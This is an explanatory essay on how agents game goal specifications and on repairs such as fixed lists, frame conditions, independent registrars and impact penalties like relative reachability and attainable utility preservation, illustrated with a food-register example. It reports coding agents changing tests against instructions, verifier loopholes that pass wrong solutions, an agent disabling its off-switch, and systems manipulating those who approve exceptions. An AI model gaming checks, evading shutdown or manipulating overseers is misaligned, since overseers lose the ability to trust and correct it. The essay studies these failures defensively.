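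The comparison shows that an agent can understand why it has a goal without adopting the purpose behind it, but not that a machine told to end suffering would behave this way. Muehlhauser and Helm were writing about a future machine whose designers write its final goal as a precise formula, and they explicitly excluded the reinforcement-learning agents of their day. A language model asked to end suffering doesn't acquire that as a final goal just by being asked, and its training may have taught it to look for what the person wants. But such training doesn't always succeed. In *ImpossibleBench*, many coding agents changed the tests despite plain instructions to leave them alone, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

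## Rewriting a goal so that removing members does not help

An agent can know a goal's purpose and still satisfy only its wording, so designers have tried to put more of the purpose into the wording. We can test their revisions on the food register. As before, the goal is for everyone on the register to be fed, and 20 of the 100 people on it are hungry. Feeding someone takes 5 units, while removing someone takes 1.

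### Requiring members or successes

The simplest repair adds an existence clause:

(for all x in D(s), P(x, s)) and D(s) has at least one member

The clause requiring at least one person to remain on the register changes nothing here, because 80 people remain after the charity strikes off the 20 who are hungry. It has an effect only if all 100 are hungry. Feeding them all would then cost 500 units, and striking them all off would cost 100. With the clause, the charity would strike off 99 people and feed one, at a cost of 104 units.

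A designer can instead require a minimum number of successes:

number of x in D(s) with P(x, s) ≥ k

If k is 100, striking people off no longer helps, since only 80 are fed. But if enrolling someone costs 1 unit, the charity can enrol 20 well-fed outsiders and leave the 20 hungry people unfed. Requiring both this minimum and the original goal doesn't prevent this, because the charity can strike off the 20 hungry people and enrol 20 well-fed outsiders for 40 units, which is still much less than the 100 units it would cost to feed the hungry.

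A minimum count works well when one success is as good as another. A factory that has to deliver 100 working lamps may replace a faulty one, but feeding one person on a food register does not make up for leaving another unfed.

### Fixing the list at the start

To protect particular people, the designer can record the register at the start, call it D₀, and require:

for all x in D₀, P(x, s)

Removing a hungry person from the list no longer helps, because the goal still covers that person. Enrolling outsiders does not help either, so the charity has to spend 100 units on food.

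A fixed list works only if P cannot be true of someone who is gone. "X is fed" requires a living person who eats, but "x is not hungry" is also true of the dead, so a fixed list did not restrain the ruler with the painless weapon.

The list also goes out of date. If ten hungry people register next month, the goal gives the charity no reason to feed them. Taking a new copy of the register each month would include them, but it would also leave out anyone the charity had removed before the copy was made.

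Rightful departures cause a different problem. Suppose one of the 20 hungry people moves abroad, where the charity cannot reach them. "Everyone in D₀ is fed" is now false whatever the charity does, so the goal gives it no reason to feed the other 19. Counting how many people in D₀ are fed avoids this, since each meal still adds to the count. The designer could also allow for departures:

for all x in D₀, P(x, s) or x left for an approved reason

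This puts an "or" back into the goal, which gives the charity a second way to meet it. If the charity approves the reasons for removal itself, it can remove hungry people from its list as easily as before.

### Requiring the output to preserve the input

A sorting program cannot return an empty list if its output must be a rearrangement of its input. Applied to the register, the same idea gives:

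D(s) = D₀, and for all x in D(s), P(x, s)

The charity may change who is fed, but it may not strike people off the list or add outsiders, even as replacements. Software engineers use the term "frame condition" for this kind of limit on what else may change.

Frame conditions are easy to leave incomplete. Abrich (2026) found this in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* by editing correct solutions to tasks that test AI agents. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a shared dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. A version that sent one of them twice also passed, because the tests matched requests to coworkers without counting the requests.

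Abrich repeated the last change in 48 AppWorld tasks and confirmed six wrong passes, all from two task templates. Adding one check on the number of new items to each template rejected all six and still passed the correct solutions. WorkArena tests agents on office software. When its checking program ran once, after the form was submitted, it passed all 36 edited runs that filled in a field nobody had mentioned.

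The same checking programs caught nearly all the edits that left work out or got it wrong, and the few that passed were harmless. This suggests that designers guard against missing items more carefully than against extra ones. But Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checking programs, so the results partly reflect where Abrich looked, and they don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

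A strict frame condition also blocks useful changes. It would stop the charity from correcting a misspelt name on the register or enrolling a hungry newcomer, so the designer has to list the permitted exceptions. The condition also protects only the details it compares. If it covers only names and inspectors visit the listed addresses, the charity could register hungry people at the addresses of well-fed households.

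### Giving missing members a value

Another repair keeps everyone in the calculation and assigns a value to those who are missing:

score = sum over x in D₀ of v(x)

Suppose v is 1 for a fed person, 0 for a hungry person and m for a missing person, and each point is worth 10 units to the charity. Feeding a hungry person takes 5 units, so the charity gains 10 − 5 = 5 units. Striking off a hungry person takes 1 unit, so the charity gains 10m − 1 units.

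| Value of a missing person | Gain from striking off a hungry person | What the charity does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | Strikes off the hungry |
| 0.5 | 4 | Feeds the hungry, but strikes off anyone it cannot feed |
| 0 | −1 | Feeds the hungry |
| −1 | −11 | Feeds the hungry |

Setting m to 0 therefore removes the incentive to strike off the hungry, but it gives the charity a reason to stop fed people from leaving the register. A fed person's departure would lower the score from 1 to 0, so the charity would spend up to 10 units to stop someone who wanted to leave, or up to 20 if m were −1. The charity is indifferent to a fed person's departure only if m is 1, and at that value striking off the hungry is more profitable than feeding them, so no single value of m solves both problems.

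A hospital in New Jersey shows what can happen when a goal still counts the members that are lost. According to ProPublica, US regulators judge heart transplant programmes partly by the share of patients alive a year after surgery, and sometimes penalise those with poor results. A patient who dies within the year counts as a failure, so a hospital cannot improve the figure by losing patients after their operations, but it can do so by keeping them alive until the year is over.

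Darryl Young received a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in September 2018 and never woke up. WNYC's *It's Very Unethical* (2019) reports that he was still in intensive care the following April. The transplant programme's survival rate had fallen to 84.2% in 2018, well below the national average. In recordings that ProPublica published, staff discussed the need to keep him alive for a year. The transplant team did not offer his family options such as hospice care. Counting a death as a failure gave his doctors a reason to put the statistic ahead of the patient.

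The designer could let a missing person's value depend on how they left. If each missing person keeps their last value, striking off a hungry person doesn't help the charity, and it isn't penalized when a fed person leaves. But the charity could then feed someone once and strike them off the same day, and they would count as fed forever. Economists who assign incomes to the dead face a similar choice.

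### Putting the list out of the agent's reach

Instead of changing what a removal is worth, a designer can give control of the register to someone else. Ideally, no action a that the agent takes would affect who belongs:

D(after a) = D(after doing nothing)

Suppose an independent registrar decides every removal, so the charity can no longer cross out names itself but can still request removals. If each request costs 1 unit and the registrar wrongly approves each one with independent probability q, removing a hungry person by repeated requests costs 1/q units on average. This is less than the 5 units a meal costs whenever q is above 20%. Feeding the person becomes cheaper if the registrar makes fewer mistakes or refuses repeated requests.

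The agent may also try to influence the registrar. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article about AI systems meant to change the world as little as possible, raises the concern that a system whose programmers approve exceptions may have a reason to manipulate them into approving more.

Locking the register doesn't protect the people on it either. If the charity frightens hungry people into withdrawing, or kills them, an honest registrar will remove their names. Similarly, Abrich points out that isolating the checking program from the agent does not catch a duplicate payment request, because the agent makes the request through the ordinary controls and never touches the checking program.

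### Penalties for closing off possibilities

These repairs protect one list at a time, and the designer has to know which list needs protecting. A broader remedy penalises an agent for any large change to its surroundings that the task does not justify. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as:

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

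The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how much weight that distance gets.

Their measure d counts lost possibilities. Let R(x, y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version it is the probability of getting there at all, so it is 1 if the agent can certainly reach y and 0 if it never can. A discounted version gives less credit to states that take longer to reach. Relative reachability is then:

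d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains do not cancel losses. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with the vase intact, so it is penalized. Making an omelette also destroys eggs permanently, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

In the register example, the penalty for removing hungry people's names depends on whether the removal is permanent. If a clerk can write the names back, every state remains reachable, so the simplest version gives no penalty. The discounted version gives a small one, because restoring the names takes time.

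Now suppose that removals are permanent and that states differ only in who remains. Each person can be present or absent, so removing one person puts half of all states out of reach. Removing a second puts half of the remainder out of reach, and after k removals the penalty is:

d = 1 − (1/2)ᵏ

The first removal adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the twentieth adds about one millionth. If the penalty's weight, β, is 100, striking off all 20 hungry people costs 20 units plus a penalty of almost 100, so the charity prefers to feed them for 100 units. But the same weight fails if a clerical error has already removed one hungry person. Feeding the other 19 costs 95 units, while striking them off costs 19 plus a further penalty of about 50, so the charity strikes off all 19.

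*Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of thought experiments for such penalties, includes a similar check, in which an agent that has broken one vase should still walk around a second. The post reports that every method its author knew of passes, but two vases are too few to show how quickly this penalty shrinks.

### What the first experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalty in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. The choice of baseline mattered a great deal.

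| Grid world | Agent's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a conveyor belt, with a hungry person at the end | Reach a goal square | With the starting state as baseline, the agent took the sushi away so that nobody could eat it |
| Vase about to fall off a conveyor belt | Take the vase off | With inaction as baseline, the discounted penalty made the agent save the vase, collect the reward and put it back |
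| Box in the way | Reach a goal square | Relative reachability made the agent push the box somewhere it could move it back from, with any baseline |

In the sushi world, a penalty meant to prevent harm led the agent to keep food from a hungry person, because eating is irreversible. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this, since the person would have eaten anyway. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under this baseline, saving it counts as a change that the agent can undo by letting it break.

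The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for taking the vase off the belt and has no reason to put it back. Relative reachability with this baseline avoided the bad behaviour in all three worlds.

These results favour the method in one respect, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each world and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who had such a measure for the real world would not need the method, since they could reward the agent for that measure directly.

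### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in what an agent could achieve if it had other goals. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of that kind the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s. If ∅ means doing nothing, then:

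penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale keeps the size of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result, and λ has the same role as β. Taking the absolute value penalizes gaining abilities as much as losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects people to shut it down could otherwise disable its off-switch and treat its continued operation as a harmless gain.

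Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, returning a rescued vase to its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The full method passed all five tests, relative reachability passed three, and an agent without a penalty passed two. They expect relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and absolute values, so the results support those two choices more than the use of auxiliary rewards.

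The agent never finishes its task if λ is above 1. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the run, so the agent can no longer collect any of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty then equals the scale, and the new reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is 1.2, finishing earns −0.2, so the agent does nothing and scores 0.

The method can also penalize feeding people more than removing them from the food register. Suppose the charity has 500 units to spend, and its success at each auxiliary goal would be proportional to the money it has left. Feeding one person costs 5 units and reduces every Qᵢ by 1%, while removing one person costs 1 unit and reduces it by 0.2%. The penalty for a meal is therefore five times the penalty for a removal. An auxiliary goal that depended on who was on the register would change this, but the designer would have to think of including one or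 happen to pick one at random.

This happens because the penalty measures the charity's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal (2026)* makes the same observation about attainable utility preservation and a related method. The paper proposes instead that the agent must first satisfy a limit on harm to the person it serves, and may pursue its own objective only within that limit.

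### Larger worlds and language-model agents

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes side effects as a large, unsolved problem. It introduces a test environment based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. An agent earns points by creating or removing certain cells, and causes side effects by disturbing green ones, which don't affect its score.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary reward, which the agent derived from random exploration. The table compares this approach with the same learning method without a penalty.

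| SafeLife task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% as many | Similar |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Create cells while new ones appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task with only one auxiliary reward and no list of things to protect. However, the agents were tested in the environments where they had trained, and at high values of λ an agent stopped moving entirely.

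*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews the problems that remained unsolved. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving on a motorway, because the car would crash. A designer who lowers λ step by step may go straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. The size of an effect is also a poor measure of its harm. A chemical plant that minimises the mass of its waste may produce a small amount of poison instead of a large amount of oxygen.

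Later researchers have changed how the penalty enters the agent's decisions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks, using a method meant to avoid interference like that in the sushi world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks a form of attainable utility preservation fourth among five aims, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task itself. With this ranking, no amount of task reward can outweigh a side effect that the penalty detects.

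*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The method also adjusts λ during use, raising it after a harmful result and lowering it after safe ones. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of violations closely matched the chosen target. The guarantee covers only the harm that someone measures, so λ would fall at a charity whose inspectors never learned of a removal.

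*Small agents should know what their tools do (2026)* reports that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects instead of training them to avoid side effects. Those tests concentrate on actions that obviously change something, such as deleting a file. *Seen Is Set in Stone (2026)* studies a less obvious kind of side effect, in which reading an item can prevent a change that the agent needs to make later.

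### A cured patient and an empty ward

A penalty for side effects can also discourage the change the designer wants. Suppose a hospital ward has ten patients with a chronic disease. A treatment would cure them permanently, and they would then go home, leaving the ward empty.

Each patient can be ill, well or dead. An ill patient could still end up in any of these three states. A cured patient can no longer become ill, so two states remain, and a dead patient has only one. If nothing else changes, relative reachability gives these penalties before multiplying by β:

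| Number of patients | Cured | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.99998 |

The penalty for curing one patient is half the penalty for killing one, but the penalty for curing all ten is nearly as large as the penalty for killing all ten. With β at 100, the agent leaves the patients ill unless it values the cure at more than 98.3 points. If its task is only to have no ill patients on the ward, the penalty for curing them is just 1.7 points lower than for killing them, so killing them would be the better plan if it saved more than 1.7 points of effort.

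The agent might also cure the patients and then cancel the effects. An example on Arbital is a system that cures cancer and kills other people to keep the world's death rate where it was. The stepwise baseline removes the reason to do this, but it can also remove the reason to prevent an accident. Lindner and colleagues repeat the example of an agent that opens a front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not undo the penalty.

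If a designer exempted every consequence of the cure, such as lower hospital incomes and a larger population, the exemption would also cover a cure that kept reproducing itself and destroyed other living things. Arbital points out that separating acceptable consequences from bad ones requires a value judgement, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How the repairs compare

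The table shows whether each repair takes away the advantage of removing a hungry person from the register. "Preventing" means stopping hungry people from joining, and "hiding" means leaving people out when someone checks who is fed.

| Repair | Destroying | Reclassifying | Preventing | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one member | Only for the last member | Only for the last member | Only if nobody else is on the list | Only for the last member |
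| Minimum number fed, with the original goal | No, if fed outsiders can join cheaply | No, if fed outsiders can join cheaply | No | No, if fed outsiders can join cheaply |
| List fixed at the start | Yes, if only the living can count as fed | Yes | No | Only if someone checks every name |
| Register must stay the same | Yes, if only the living can count as fed | Yes | No, and it blocks newcomers itself | Only if it also protects the details that inspectors use |
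| Value for missing members | Yes, if the value is low enough | Yes, if the value is low enough | Only if someone estimates who is missing | Yes, if hidden people count as missing |
| Independent registrar | No | Yes, if the registrar is hard to mislead | Only if the registrar also handles applications | Only if an independent person also does the checking |
| Relative reachability | Partly, and less with each loss | Little or not at all if reversible | Little or not at all if reversible | Little or not at all if reversible |
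| Attainable utility preservation | Only if it affects the agent's options | Only if it affects the agent's options | Only if it affects the agent's options | Only if it affects the agent's options |

Combining repairs works better than using any one alone. A designer could fix the register's initial list, let an independent registrar add newcomers and approve departures, and have someone other than the charity check every name. This would block most of the easy ways to game the goal, but it costs more to run and needs reliable checkers.

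### Deciding who belongs

Even this combination leaves the registrar to decide who should be on the list. If 30 more hungry people in the town never applied, the charity can fully meet the repaired goal without feeding any of them. The designer could redefine the domain as everyone in the town, but would then have to decide whether it includes visitors, prisoners or a family that leaves next week.

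A formula can require an approved reason for each removal, but it cannot determine which reasons deserve approval. For example, people may disagree about whether to remove someone who missed three appointments, because that person could have found work or could be too ill to come.

Adding detail to a goal may not be enough for a very capable agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* proves, in a mathematical model, that such an agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect description of what people want, unless the description contains an astronomical amount of information about what they want. In the same model, an agent with suitably limited abilities can do useful work with a modest description. A clause that protects names on a register adds very little information by this standard, so it is better suited to a charity's software than to an agent that could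 find every plan its designers overlooked.
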